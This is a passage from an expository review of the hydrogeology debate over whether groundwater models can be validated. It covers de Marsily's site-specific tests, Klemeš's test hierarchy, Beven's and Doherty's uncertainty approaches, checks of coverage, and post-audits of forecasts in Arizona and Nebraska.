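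The word "validation" remained in use despite these objections. An EPA white paper (1994) cited Konikow and Bredehoeft's article and that of Oreskes and colleagues, but still set out procedures for "model validation", which combined peer review with statistical measures of performance. In 2012 *Ground Water* reprinted Bredehoeft and Konikow's 1993 editorial to mark its influence on generations of hydrogeologists, together with their *Reflections on our Model Validation editorial* (2012). Andréassian, writing thirty years after the original exchange, thought it sensible to adopt a softer, better-defined word, but doubted that anyone could easily change the profession's habits. He compared the effort to the Académie Française's campaign against English words, which has had limited success.

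## The case that models can and must be validated for a stated use

Konikow and Bredehoeft's article drew a reply in the same volume of *Advances in Water Resources*. Ghislain de Marsily, a hydrogeologist at the University of Paris VI, wrote it with P. Combes and P. Goblet. They thought it excessive to invoke Popper as a reason to stop testing groundwater models thoroughly. (Konikow and Bredehoeft had not asked anyone to stop. They objected to calling a passed test a validation.)

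The main argument comes from de Marsily and his colleagues, whom Andréassian quotes in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. They wrote that a groundwater model relies essentially on mass balance and Darcy's law. Mass balance is a principle, and they did not expect anyone to argue seriously that it might one day prove false. Darcy's law is an empirical observation that has held in a huge number of cases and failed in a few special ones, but they considered those departures unimportant in most applications.

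That leaves the model's geometry (the arrangement of its layers and boundaries) and its parameters in doubt. De Marsily and his colleagues wanted modellers to check both by using the calibrated model to predict measurements not used in the calibration. If the prediction fails, the modeller refines the model. If it succeeds, it supports the earlier choices and "increases the confidence" in the model, though they did not claim that it gives certainty.

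This answers Popper only in part. A site model contains particular claims as well as general laws, for example that solid rock closes off one end of an aquifer. A borehole in the right place can settle such a claim for practical purposes, but a site model contains too many of them to check each one by drilling.

Bredehoeft and Konikow (1992), in *Reply to comment by G. de Marsily, P. Combes, and P. Goblet*, repeated their objection to the word "valid" but agreed that post-audits are useful. Both sides therefore recommended similar work, but at different times. A post-audit takes place once the wells are pumping or the waste is in the ground. De Marsily's test uses existing data, so a modeller can finish it before anyone acts on the prediction, and an authority deciding whether to grant a licence needs a test at that stage.

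### The limits de Marsily set on fitted models

Two years later de Marsily (1994), in *Quelques réflexions sur l'utilisation des modèles en hydrologie*, defined validation as the check by which modellers try to make sure that a model represents the real world well. This definition is close to the official ones that Oreskes and colleagues attacked in the same year. His modest method was to fit the model to one part of the record and compare it with the rest.

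De Marsily was much more critical of the models than the 1992 reply might suggest. In his view, most hydrological models are black boxes. The modeller supplies observed inputs and outputs, and the relation between them comes from fitting, as in a neural network. He thought that adding physical equations changed this less than it seems to. One of his examples was GR3, a French model that converts rainfall into river flow using three parameters, one of which supposedly represents soil moisture. Its author noticed that he could rename this parameter "percentage of the basin that is saturated", a quantity from a competing theory, without changing any equations. De Marsily called the physics claimed for such models a swindle. He made a similar point about SHE, a far more elaborate model that uses the known equations for surface and underground water. The parameter value required for a cell 100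 m across has little to do with the value measured in a laboratory on a sample 5 cm wide, even though both have the same name.

He therefore proposed three rules for fitted models, borrowed from classical tragedy. Unity of place confines a model to the area where the modeller fitted it. Unity of action confines it to the processes operating at the time, and unity of time requires that the system has not changed. If farmers start to plough deeper, a fitted model of nitrate in their soil no longer applies. He also counted a change from radial to parallel flow as a change of action. A new well changes the flow around it from parallel to radial, so if planners applied this rule strictly, they could not use a fitted model to decide where to put a well.

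This reading is too strict for some models. If Darcy's law and mass balance are beyond doubt, they still apply when pumping begins. A modeller who knows the strip's boundaries, and knows that its transmissivity is 500 m²/day, can predict the effect of the first wells there. But calibration on undisturbed heads does not reveal the transmissivity. Unity of action is a sensible rule for parameters that come only from such a calibration, but it is less compelling for parameters measured independently at a suitable scale.

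De Marsily made a similar distinction. Some effects cannot be observed when the model has to predict them, such as a leak from a future repository or the response of the Seine to a treatment plant that Paris has not built. For these he wanted modellers to take the geometry from geology and the parameters from measurements of individual processes. A model built this way does not have to obey the three unities. The modeller deliberately includes uncertainty by generating many equally plausible versions of the ground, all consistent with the boreholes, to obtain a range of predictions.

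If a few measurements of the system's behaviour do exist, de Marsily preferred to use them to test such a model rather than to calibrate it. He would reject the model if the measurements all fell on the same side of its average prediction. He would consider it validated if they fell on both sides and 95 per cent of them lay within two standard deviations of the average.

He asked for several sets of data, such as several tracer experiments, and the number matters. If the model's range really captures only 70 per cent of outcomes, the results of five independent experiments would still all fall inside it with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about one in six. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the range captures at least 95 per cent of outcomes requires 59 results in a row inside it. Small samples can also make a sound model look biased. With three experiments, there is a one in four chance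 that all the results will fall on the same side of the model's average, even if that average is exactly right. A very wide range will pass almost any test, so the user also has to ask whether it is narrow enough to help with the decision.

### Validation for one site and one use

Later definitions are more exact about what a successful test establishes. In *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, which Andréassian quotes, Refsgaard and Knudsen (1996) defined validation as demonstrating that a model of a specific site can make accurate predictions outside its calibration period, with errors within acceptable limits. They added that nobody can ever validate a general modelling system in this way.

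Oreskes and colleagues had taken almost the opposite position, allowing the word "valid" for a general code but not for its results at a site. They meant internal consistency, which a code can have wherever it is used, while the other group meant agreement between predictions and measurements, which can be checked only at a particular site.

Davis, of Sandia National Laboratories, had reached a similar position from HYDROCOIN, the international comparison of groundwater codes. The participants simulated laboratory and field experiments but did not achieve "true validation". Davis nonetheless concluded that validation is specific to a site and a purpose. The ecologist Edward Rykiel made purpose central in *Testing ecological models* (1996), which Andréassian also quotes. Rykiel distinguished whether a model is acceptable for its intended use from how much it tells us about the real system.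 He used "validation" only for the first, to mean that the model meets stated performance requirements. The second is a matter of ordinary hypothesis testing, whose results are always provisional.

For the strip aquifer, a claim of this type might be that the model predicts the drawdown at the no-flow boundary to within 0.5 m, for extraction of up to 0.2 m³/day per metre of width, over the next twenty years. Measurements can contradict this claim, but it does not imply that the far end of the strip is really rock or that the model would be useful for a different purpose.

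The organisations responsible for radioactive waste had a practical interest in such a definition. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD-NEA, 2019) counted 22 organisations from 12 countries in the first phase of INTRAVAL alone. In Switzerland, regulations specifically required validation. McKinley, Alexander and colleagues (1998), in *An Approach to Validation of Solubility Databases for Performance Assessment*, took validation to mean showing that data or a model are appropriate for the intended use. McKinley worked for Nagra, the Swiss waste disposal cooperative.

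Their example concerns the chemistry of a proposed repository in northern Switzerland rather than groundwater flow, but it shows how the argument works. The safety assessment needed a limit on how much uranium could dissolve in the water next to the waste. It used a realistic value of 10⁻⁷ moles per litre and a cautious one of 7 × 10⁻⁵. Laboratory results ranged from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴, but deep Swiss groundwaters contained only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻⁹, and data from an underground laboratory in Canada also pointed to very low values. McKinley and colleagues judged a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ to be realistic. They considered the database validated because it overestimated the solubility by three to five orders of magnitude.

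The uranium solubility was too far off to represent nature correctly, but it was fit for purpose because the assessment had only to show that a repository was feasible, and the overestimate raised the calculated releases. Niobium needed even less evidence, because its small inventory and the slow corrosion of the waste glass kept releases low whatever the solubility. McKinley and colleagues warned that the same generous margins might be unsuitable for comparing two rock types or two designs, because they could hide real differences.

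An error that is cautious in one calculation can be dangerous in another. Suppose the high-flow model describes the strip correctly but a planner uses the low-flow model. The planner will expect 2 m of drawdown and get 1 m, so the error is cautious for a well owner. But twice as much water is flowing through the aquifer as the planner thinks, so a contaminant will reach the river in half the predicted time if the thickness and porosity are as assumed. McKinley and colleagues noted a similar condition in their own case, where assuming unlimited solubility is cautious only if colloids, which are tiny suspended particles, cannot pass through the clay around the waste.

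### Who sets the acceptable error, and when

In *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, Nordstrom (2012), a geochemist at the USGS, found most official definitions of validation empty because they set no clear standard. The Swiss nuclear inspectorate, for example, defined validation in 1993 as providing confidence that a computer code is applicable to a specific repository, and Nordstrom asked who decides how much confidence is enough. He also doubted that a consultant with a well-funded contract to validate a model would report that the job was pointless, and suspected that the same consultant could have invalidated the model if the agency had asked. He did not document a case, but the National Academies committee and Oreskes and colleagues had both remarked that modellers rarely report that a model has failed.

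The standard can often be derived from the decision the model will inform, so it need not be arbitrary. Suppose pumps along the strip's boundary stop working if the head falls by more than 1.5 m. If a model predicts a fall of 1 m, it can underestimate the fall by up to 0.5 m and the pumps will still work. If the test allowed an error of 1 m, a model could pass even though the actual fall would stop the pumps. The pumps' owners, or the authority that protects the pumps, are better placed than the modeller to set the limit.

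They also have to set the requirement before they see the result. Replacing an unattainable requirement with a more plausible one, as Tsang was prepared to do, may be reasonable while people are still planning the study, but doing so after a failed test turns a failure into a pass.

Even an error limit fixed in advance can mislead if the test is much shorter than the prediction. With a storage coefficient of 0.1, the low-flow model predicts 0.61 m of drawdown after one year of pumping at 0.2 m³/day per metre. The high-flow model, with twice the storage, predicts 0.30 m. If the high-flow model is right, the low-flow model's error after one year is only 0.31 m, which is within a limit of 0.5 m, but the error will eventually grow to 1 m. A percentage limit would reveal the problem, because the low-flow model predicts twice the true drawdown at every date. The auditor would still have to distinguish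 a difference of 0.3 m from ordinary water-table fluctuations, and a lasting 10% fall in recharge alone lowers the head at the boundary by up to 0.5 m.

### Klemeš's four tests

Vit Klemeš, a former president of the International Association of Hydrological Sciences, had proposed a more demanding programme of tests in 1986. He designed it for river-basin models, which calculate streamflow from rain and snow. According to Andréassian, the tests become harder as their conditions move further from those of the calibration.

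| Test | Calibrate the model on | Then test it on |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | A separate period in the same basin |
| Proxy-basin | One basin | A neighbouring basin, with the same parameters |
| Differential split-sample | A wet or cold period | A dry or warm period in the same basin, or the reverse |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | One basin under one set of conditions | A neighbouring basin under contrasting conditions |

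Modelers can usually run the split-sample test on a groundwater model with a decade or two of measurements. But the test is weak if conditions hardly change, because both the low-flow and the high-flow model would pass.

Few groundwater models could undergo the proxy-basin test, because transmissivity depends on the rock, which may be different in the next valley. De Marsily knew of no evidence that parameters fitted at one site work at another, except where the ground is very uniform. He thought it more promising to transfer the relationship between geology and parameters, so that a modeller could derive values for the new site from its geology. In 1994, hardly anyone had studied this.

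The differential split-sample test is the most useful of the four for groundwater, provided that the periods compared differ in a condition to which the candidate models respond differently. For the two models of the strip, comparing years with and without pumping would work. Five and a half years after the wells start, the low-flow model predicts about 1.4 m of drawdown and the high-flow model about 0.7 m. Comparing wet and dry years, the obvious choice for a river, would not distinguish the two models because they respond identically to any change in recharge. Many developed aquifers have a history of changing extraction that modellers could use for the test, but in an undeveloped aquifer they would have to wait until pumping begins.

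Very few groundwater models could be put through the combined test, which changes both the place and the conditions. A model of a waste repository would need something like it, because the conditions of interest have not yet occurred at the site. However, Refsgaard and Knudsen applied the whole scheme to three river-basin models of increasing complexity, so the tests are practical where suitable records exist.

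Whether a model's success under familiar conditions carries over to new ones depends on which models the test could have ruled out. Carrera et al. (1993), in *A discussion on validation of hydrogeological models*, pointed out that even an invalid model will produce predictions close to measurements if the experiment tests only the aspects of the model that calibration has already determined well. They added that a very good representation of the aquifer can predict poorly when its parameters are uncertain. For these reasons they rejected "classical" validation and recommended choosing among several candidate models by examining their errors, whether their parameter values are reasonable, and their scores on statistical criteria.

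Their argument applies to a split-sample test in the undisturbed strip. Passing that test provides real evidence about heads in the next undisturbed decade but almost none about the effect of pumping. The defenders can answer this objection, but only if "stated use" includes the conditions of use and the test includes those conditions or something that depends on the same properties of the ground.

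In print, Klemeš hoped that wider testing would reduce "the most glaring abuses of simulation models". Many years later he wrote privately to Andréassian that he had always been sceptical and had known that modellers would use any available excuse to avoid the tests. He thought that those with a product to market knew "only too well that they would not pass". This is one expert's opinion of his colleagues, and he gave no count of tests avoided or failed. It is also about what modellers do, so it does not show that they could not run the tests. But if he was right, a model described as validated will usually have passed only the easiest test. The more than 750 citations of his paper by the end of 2021 are not evidence against this, since an author can cite a test without running it.

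In 2009, Andréassian and several colleagues argued that hydrologists should put their models through what they called crash tests. Just as car makers destroy some of their cars on purpose to learn from them, hydrologists would push models to their limits and slightly beyond. The tests would use varied river basins, and many of them, because a single success may be luck.

### Explaining and predicting

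The two sides disagree partly because they judged models by different standards. In 1976 the ecologist Hal Caswell proposed judging theoretical models, which offer insight into how a system works, by Popper's method of conjecture and refutation. He reserved the word "validation" for models meant to predict. The same model can be used for both purposes and succeed at only one. The statistician Galit Shmueli's *To explain or to predict?* (2010) similarly treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities that every model has to some degree.

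The low-flow model of the strip can make correct predictions even if its description of the aquifer is false. If the far end is really a flow divide and the true recharge, transmissivity and storage are half the model's values, the model still predicts every drawdown on the near side correctly.

The model would also fail for another use. The real river receives 0.5 m³/day per metre of bank from the strip before pumping, not 1 m³/day. When the wells extract 0.2 m³/day per metre, they take only half from this river and the rest from the far side. An agency protecting the river's flow should therefore reject a model that the well owners could safely use.

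Based on this distinction, Andréassian sided with de Marsily and concluded that validation is "possible and necessary". Under his definition, modellers must consider a model's objectives and its spatial and temporal scale, and judge explanation and prediction separately. They must test predictions against measurements they did not use for calibration, preferably ones that require the model to extrapolate. If they cannot assess a model's validity in absolute terms, they can still compare it with other models. He acknowledged that his definition leans towards surface hydrologists' view of models.

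Accurate prediction and correct explanation are harder to separate when conditions change. A planner can ignore the mistake about the flow divide as long as the wells stay on the boundary. If a town on the far side starts pumping, the low-flow model predicts no effect because it represents the town's aquifer as solid rock, an error that its past accuracy did not reveal. A planner who intends to use a model outside the conditions it was tested under therefore has to care whether its explanation is roughly right, even if the planner only wants a number.

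### What remains once the word is fixed

Much of the dispute disappears when each side uses the other's definition. De Marsily's tests do not achieve validation in the sense of guaranteeing that a model is correct, and he did not say that they did. Konikow and Bredehoeft's logic does not rule out validation in the sense of staying within a stated error at a stated site. Their closing paragraph, reproduced in the 1993 USGS memorandum, described the usual testing as "only a limited demonstration of the reliability of the model". De Marsily thought that each success increases confidence. These views are compatible, since a limited demonstration can reasonably increase confidence by a limited amount. According to Andréassian, Oreskes and colleagues commended de Marsily's position as honest but doubted that anyone could easily market it.

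Nordstrom's own example shows that the disagreement may be small. In 1971 Donald Langmuir calculated whether shallow groundwater in Pennsylvania limestone had reached chemical equilibrium with calcite, the main mineral in the rock, and found that it had, as one would expect. Nordstrom called this a helpful test and agreed that the model had worked well enough for that aquifer. He questioned only the need to call it validation, a word that to him suggests something done once that never has to be repeated.

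Changing the word did not remove every disagreement, because people still had to judge from the evidence how far a model could be validated. In July 1994 the U.S. Department of Energy held a meeting in Denver about validation for Yucca Mountain. Nordstrom recalls that the participants agreed to stop using the term, and that "confidence-building" was the most popular replacement. They also agreed that nobody could validate a model of the entire repository system, but many thought partial validation was possible for small-scale models of single processes.

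The waste programmes have since kept the word "validation" but use it for a narrower claim. By 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency had replaced "good" representation with "adequate" in its definition, and mentioned the controversy over long-term migration from repositories. Finsterle and Lanyon (2022), in *Pragmatic Validation of Numerical Models Used for the Assessment of Radioactive Waste Repositories*, aimed to corroborate models of particular sites and their usefulness for a specific purpose. A task force run by SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, adopted this approach. According to *SKB Task Force GWFTS* (2022), its members began by predicting flow and the movement of dissolved substances in single fractures, using data from a block of rock from the Flivik quarry. As part of this continuing work, Finsterle (2026), in *Evaluation of Task 10.2.2*, assessed predictions of flow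 through a fracture of known shape under different loads.

Such experiments give modellers a definite outcome to compare with a prediction, but a fracture in a quarried block differs greatly from a repository. People who accept the same definition of validation can still disagree about how far a result extends beyond the place, period and conditions of the test, and about how often models built from ordinary field data come within an error that their users can accept. Evidence on the second question has to come from comparing old predictions with later measurements from wells.

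## The case for rejecting poor models and reporting uncertainty

Konikow and Bredehoeft denied that anyone could declare a groundwater model valid, while de Marsily held that modellers could do so for a stated use. Other hydrologists wanted to stop classing models as valid or invalid. Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed five post-audits in *The role of the postaudit in model validation* (1992) and judged that a post-audit will probably never validate a model, because nobody can describe a site fully enough. They asked modellers to follow a good protocol, document the calibration fully and analyse the uncertainty of their predictions. A water manager can then see how the modeller arrived at the forecast and how far off it might be, even though the study does not declare the model valid.

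According to Andréassian's *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, Gorokhovski and Nute took a similar view in 1996, considering validation in Popper's sense impossible and proposing work on better estimates of uncertainty. But IESC (2022), a scientific committee that advises the Australian government, observed that environmental impact assessments still relied on a single groundwater model with no uncertainty analysis. It considered this insufficient for predicting the range of possible impacts and how likely they are.

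### Keeping every model that passes

Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, turned this attitude into a procedure. He starts from nonuniqueness, which he calls equifinality, a term from the study of landforms for similar landscapes produced by different processes and histories. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) argued that hydrologists should expect many acceptable models of any real site. A modeller who keeps only the best fit discards others that are nearly as good, and new data may well change which one is best.

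Standard statistics can make the best model look far more certain than it is. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a model's likelihood is roughly proportional to its error variance raised to the power −n/2, where n is the number of measurements. With 1,000 measurements, a model whose error variance is 5 per cent larger than the best model's is about 39 billion times less likely. That would be reasonable if one of the models were correct and the errors were random, but Beven objects that hydrologists can seldom assume either, because missing processes and poor input data produce errors that persist and change character over time.

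In his procedure, the modeller sets a lowest and a highest acceptable value for each measurement. These limits of acceptability must allow for faulty instruments and for the difference in scale between measurements and model cells. The modeller then runs a large number of models with different parameters, structures and inputs, and rejects any model whose results fall outside the limits for any measurement. All the remaining models contribute to the prediction, and those that fit more closely can receive more weight. When new measurements arrive, the modeller repeats the test.

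Beven's early example comes from geophysics. In 1968 Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and compared them with the planet's mass, its moment of inertia, the travel times of seismic waves and 97 of its natural periods of vibration. The standard model of the time failed, while six of the random models passed every test. Press discarded three of those six as physically implausible.

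In the strip aquifer, the low-flow and high-flow models both pass a test on heads, so the predicted drawdown is 1 to 2 m. Gauging the river then rules out the high-flow model and leaves only the prediction of 2 m.

The range shrinks to a single value only because the example started with two candidates. In a more realistic case, a modeller might try every combination of a recharge between 0.0001 and 0.0006 m/day and a transmissivity between 250 and 1,500 m²/day, and reject any that missed a measured head by more than 0.25 m or the measured river flow by more than 10 per cent.

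| Measurements used | Transmissivity of the surviving models (m²/day) | Predicted drawdown at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 to 1,500 | 0.67 to 4 m |
| Heads in three wells | 250 to 1,500 | 0.67 to 4 m |
| Heads and river flow | 429 to 579 | 1.7 to 2.3 m |

The heads eliminate about 93 per cent of the combinations but do not narrow the prediction at all. They reject mismatched pairs of recharge and transmissivity, but every transmissivity still fits them when paired with a suitable recharge. The river gauging provides nearly all the useful constraint. *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, which sets out the same approach, recommends better observations as one of the most effective ways to make such tests more rigorous.

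### When every model fails

Sometimes every version of a model fails the test. Parkin and colleagues tested a version of SHE, the elaborate model that de Marsily had criticised, against 13 limits they had set in advance, and every parameter set failed ten of them. Van Straten and Keesman had to widen their limits by 50 per cent before any version of their simplest model of algae in Lake Veluwe passed. In *UPH Problem 20* (2024), Beven, Page and colleagues rejected all 100,000 parameter sets of a river catchment model, then tried applying the limits with an allowance for errors in timing.

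Beven and Lane (2022), in *On (in)validating environmental models*, welcome such results and want hydrologists to speak of invalidation instead of validation. A total failure forces the modeller to look for a fault in the model's structure, its inputs or the measurements. An agency that has to rule on an application for new wells will find that failure less welcome. It can widen the limits, which Beven allows if the modeller argues for the change openly, or it can decide without a model. Either way, the agency learns that the available models describe the site less well than it had hoped, which a best-fit calibration would have concealed.

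Rejecting a model after a failed test does not show which assumption was wrong, a difficulty that Oreskes and colleagues had already raised. Beven also wrote, in *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes* (2012), that all environmental models can be falsified if one looks closely enough. Whether a model is rejected therefore depends heavily on the limits of error the modeller sets. In the strip, a modeller who allowed for a 100 per cent error in the river gauging would have kept the high-flow model.

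There is also no neutral rule for how many misses to tolerate. Beven and Lane considered allowing a model to fail on 5 per cent of the observations, as a statistician might, but pointed out that a flood model could then miss all the largest peaks. A groundwater model could likewise pass despite failing at the few wells closest to the proposed pumping.

Beven and Lane want the people with a stake in the project to agree before the test, with expert advice, on what counts as fit for purpose. They want the modeller to record the reasons so that others can review them. A comparison of 21 land-surface models for a large catchment in northern Scandinavia gives some grounds for this caution. The results varied widely, but the 26 researchers rejected only one model, because its water budget did not balance. Beven and Lane suspected that they kept the rest out of loyalty to a professional community,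 though the researchers themselves had pointed to the difficulty of interpreting differences between such complex models.

### What Doherty thinks a model can promise

John Doherty, who developed the widely used calibration software PEST, reached a similar position through probability theory. In a 2011 editorial that Andréassian quotes, he wrote that quantifying uncertainty, and reducing it as far as the data permit, is "the only thing that [a model] has a right to claim". He thought critics too often dismissed simple models for not looking like the real ground.

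Doherty and Moore (2021), in *Decision-Support Modelling viewed through the lens of Model Complexity*, call a digital replica of the subsurface impossible. They see modelling as a way of combining what geologists know about a site with measurements of how its water has behaved. The rule for combining them is Bayes' equation,

P(k|h) ∝ P(h|k) P(k)

where k stands for the unknown properties of the ground and h for the measurements. P(k) describes what the modeller considers plausible before using the measurements. P(h|k) is higher for properties that reproduce the measurements well, and multiplying the two gives the updated probabilities, P(k|h). In practice the modeller often generates hundreds of versions of the ground, adjusts each until it fits, and reports the spread of their predictions.

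How much the spread narrows depends on the prediction. PEST's *Uncertainty*, a help page for the software, warns that fitting past measurements may do little to reduce the uncertainty of a prediction that depends on properties the measurements barely constrain, just as fitting the heads did little to narrow the range of drawdown in the strip. Fitting helps most with forecasts that resemble the past record in type, place and pumping. Doherty and Moore would accept a fairly simple model for those, even if some of its parameters take on unrealistic values to make up for its faults. Where the record contains almost nothing relevant, they suggest either a detailed model with randomly generated geology or a simple worst-case calculation. Most management questions fall between these extremes and require a compromise.

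Doherty's approach needs one probability distribution for the ground's properties and another for the measurement errors. According to the PEST page, modellers may have to guess both. Beven particularly distrusts the error distribution because it can hide a fault in the model. He accepts standard statistics for real-time forecasts that new data continually correct, but prefers explicit limits for predicting how a system will respond years ahead. Either approach would still give the planner of the strip's wells a range of drawdowns.

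### The models that nobody proposed

A range covers only the models someone thought to include. Every model in the table above has solid rock at the far end of the strip. That end could instead be a flow divide, with recharge of 0.0002 m/day and a transmissivity of 500 m²/day. The heads and the river flow would still match the measurements exactly, but the wells would draw half their water from beyond the divide and the drawdown would be 1 m. The river gauging narrowed the range to between 1.7 and 2.3 m, which made the forecast look better, but the true drawdown would be well outside that range.

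Carrera and Pool (2014), in *Addressing Conceptual Model Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Model Prediction Errors*, consider conceptual errors the largest source of uncertainty in long-term predictions and the hardest to assess. They argue that existing methods depend heavily on the modeller's ingenuity in proposing alternatives. In *Providing scientific certainty*, Guillaume and Jakeman (2012) note the irony that anyone who calculates bounds on a prediction assumes that people can quantify their own uncertainty.

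Mathews and Vial (2017), in *Overcoming Model Simplifications When Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty*, showed mathematically that standard calibration of a simplified model can produce uncertainty ranges that are too narrow. They noted that the simplification need not worsen the fit, so modellers may get no warning of the problem. This is a difficulty for methods that rely on visible misfit, such as Beven's.

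As a partial remedy, the PEST page suggests making doubtful assumptions adjustable. In the strip, the modeller could let the share of pumped water that comes from beyond the boundary vary from nothing to one half. The predicted drawdown would then range from about 0.9 to 2.3 m, which includes the true value. This is better than calibrating two or three alternative models and taking the gap between their predictions as the uncertainty, which the page criticises for ignoring the many parameter values that would fit each model. But it works only if the modeller suspects the boundary in the first place. The page warns that a prediction based on an unexamined assumption may be biased by an unknown amount.

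Continued measurement offers some protection against a wrong boundary. If the storage coefficient is 0.1, the models with rock at the far end predict between 1.3 and 1.5 m of drawdown after five and a half years of pumping, but the wells would have only 0.7 m. With error limits of 0.25 m, every surviving model would fail, and the modeller would have to reconsider the boundary. Bredehoeft called new data that overturn a conceptual model a surprise, and found surprises fairly common.

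### Checking ranges against outcomes

A post-audit can test a range as well as a single forecast. If modellers publish many 95 per cent ranges, about 95 per cent of them should contain the measured outcome. Statisticians call the share of ranges that contain the outcome "coverage". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes ranges with too little coverage as overconfident and ranges with too much as underconfident. The auditor also has to know what each range was meant to include. If the modellers assumed a particular pumping rate, a fair comparison requires rerunning the model at the actual rate.

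Small samples are as much of a problem here as in de Marsily's tests. An overconfident modeller whose 95 per cent ranges capture only 80 per cent of outcomes has about a 1 in 5 chance of missing no more than twice in 20 independent forecasts. That is close to the one miss an accurate modeller should expect. *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) observes that people who measure coverage rarely account for this uncertainty formally, and offers a method that judges several levels together, such as 50, 80 and 95 per cent ranges.

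Many wells in one aquifer don't solve the problem of small numbers. If the strip ends at a divide, the outcomes at wells 0, 1,250, 2,500 and 3,750 m from the boundary all fall outside their predicted ranges, because one mistake has doubled every prediction. If it ends in rock and the transmissivity is 500 m²/day, all four outcomes fall within their ranges. The four wells amount to roughly one test, so a convincing estimate of coverage needs forecasts from many separately modelled sites.

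Coverage is an average, so it can be high even when the ranges are unreliable for one kind of forecast. For example, 90 of 100 forecasts might concern undisturbed heads and the other ten new pumping. If the outcomes fall inside the ranges for all of the first group and half of the second, overall coverage is 95 per cent, but the ranges that matter to someone planning a well are wrong half the time.

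The test suits Doherty's ranges better than Beven's. Beven states that his limits do not guarantee that a given share of observations will fall inside the predicted range. His surviving models might all err in the same direction on a measurement, each by an acceptable amount, and their range would then exclude it. A modeller who reports such a range to a water manager should therefore not call it a 95 per cent range unless its coverage has some independent support.

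*Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence (2026)* used invented aquifers to test what happens when a modeller's starting assumptions about the ground, the P(k) in Bayes' equation, come from an archive of earlier reconstructions. With assumptions learned from a curated archive, the reported ranges contained the true values less often than stated, whereas ranges based on an ideal set of assumptions achieved their stated coverage. A correction using reference cases kept out of the archives restored the coverage, but only by widening the ranges a great deal. The result suggests that modellers can pass overconfidence on to their successors, though the setting was artificial and the flow model simplified.

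The study used synthetic aquifers because measuring coverage requires knowing the true values, which field data rarely provide. Post-audits can provide them for quantities that people later measure, such as heads and drawdowns. Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard checked an uncertainty range in their post-audit of a model for a Danish motorway and found it too narrow, but a single project cannot establish how often such ranges fail.

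## Predictions checked before the 1992 dispute

By 1992 hydrologists had compared a small number of old groundwater forecasts with what happened. Five of these cases, all American, are documented well enough to follow from the calibration to the auditor's explanation of the result. Most of the forecasts gave a single value or a few scenarios without a probability range, so the audits could measure how far off the forecasts were but not how often outcomes fell within a predicted range.

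### Pumping in central Arizona

Farmers in the Salt River Valley and the lower Santa Cruz River basin irrigated their land from more than 4,000 wells. Between 1923 and 1964 the water table fell by about 140 feet on average and by as much as 360 feet in places. Anderson (1968), in *Electrical-Analog Analysis of Ground-Water Depletion in Central Arizona*, forecast how much further it would fall by 1974 and 1984. (This is T. W. Anderson of the USGS, not the Mary Anderson who reviewed post-audits in 1992.)

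The model was an electrical circuit. Current spreads through a grid of resistors and capacitors the way water spreads through an aquifer, so the resistors represented the aquifer's resistance to flow, the capacitors its storage, and the voltage its head. One inch of circuit represented a mile of ground, and microseconds represented years of pumping. Anderson drew current from the grid to simulate the wells and read the fall in head from an oscilloscope.

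Anderson had too few pumping tests to map the transmissivity, so he estimated it from each well's yield per foot of drawdown. On the first trial the circuit was wrong for about half the area. He then lowered the storage coefficient from 19 per cent to 15 or 10 per cent where the sediments were fine or cemented. He also added recharge along the Gila River to represent water that had once seeped away or evaporated but stayed in the ground after the water table dropped. With these changes the model reproduced the water-level declines from 1923 to 1942, to 1952 and to 1964, and Anderson called it "a valid representation of the actual hydrologic system" for those years. The three periods overlap, however, and he had no later measurements in reserve, so the forecast was the first independent test.

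For the forecast he assumed that farmers would go on pumping 3.2 million acre-feet a year, the average rate for 1958–64, in the same places. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) He expected them to pump less, because water costs more to lift as it gets deeper, and he warned that the forecast would overstate the decline in water levels. He kept the rate constant for simplicity and because he had no information pointing to a significant change. The model gave an average decline of about 50 feet across the region by 1974.

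Konikow's *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* compared the forecast with the water-level changes in 77 wells from 1965 to 1974. The predicted and observed changes correlated poorly. The predicted declines were 73 feet too large on average, with a standard deviation of 47 feet. The 73 feet is an average over 77 wells and Anderson's 50 feet is an average over 3,500 square miles, so subtracting the first from the second would be a mistake.

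Konikow found that the error in the assumed total pumping was large enough to account for the bias. The bias and the standard deviation of 47 feet combine to a root-mean-square error of about 87 feet, and the bias accounts for about 70 per cent of the mean squared error. A planner who had known the right total in advance could have removed most of the mean squared error. But the standard deviation would have remained, and if the errors were roughly normal, the predictions for about a third of the wells would still have been off by more than 47 feet.

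The pumping assumption could also have caused the scatter, if the modeller had put the right amount of pumping in the wrong places. The largest errors in head should then lie roughly where the largest errors in pumping lie, but Konikow found no such correlation. This evidence is only suggestive, because a well also lowers the head some distance away. He suspected that the errors arose partly because the model treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and left out land subsidence. Clay layers compact and release water when the head falls, which slows the decline.

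Anderson had already described the two-dimensional treatment as probably the model's most important simplification. The upper sand and gravel supplied most of the water, and the silt and clay below yielded less. He reasoned that as the wells drained the upper layer, either the water table would fall faster or people would have to pump less. He thought the affected areas would still be small in 1984.

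So the modeller had named two of the weaknesses that the auditor later blamed. Strictly speaking, his forecast applied only if pumping was 3.2 million acre-feet a year, so the lower actual pumping does not refute it. But an irrigation district deciding how deep to drill needed to know how much the forecast overstated the decline, and his warning included no estimate of that.

### Irrigation in Nebraska's Blue River basin

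The forecast for the Blue River basin looked more accurate than it was. In 1965, Emery had also used an electric analog model to predict how far irrigation would lower the water table by 1982 and how much water it would take from the rivers. *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska* (Alley and Emery, 1986) re-examined the forecast after the 17 years had passed.

The USGS printed maps of the predicted and measured declines side by side. The contours on both maps lie between 5 and 30 feet, although the measured ones form a more complicated pattern. The declines are similar in size only because the underestimate of irrigation partly cancelled the model's own error. With the actual withdrawals, the original model would have predicted much larger declines than those measured. Alley and Emery wrote that the model overestimated the fall in water levels even though it used too low an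 estimate of withdrawals.

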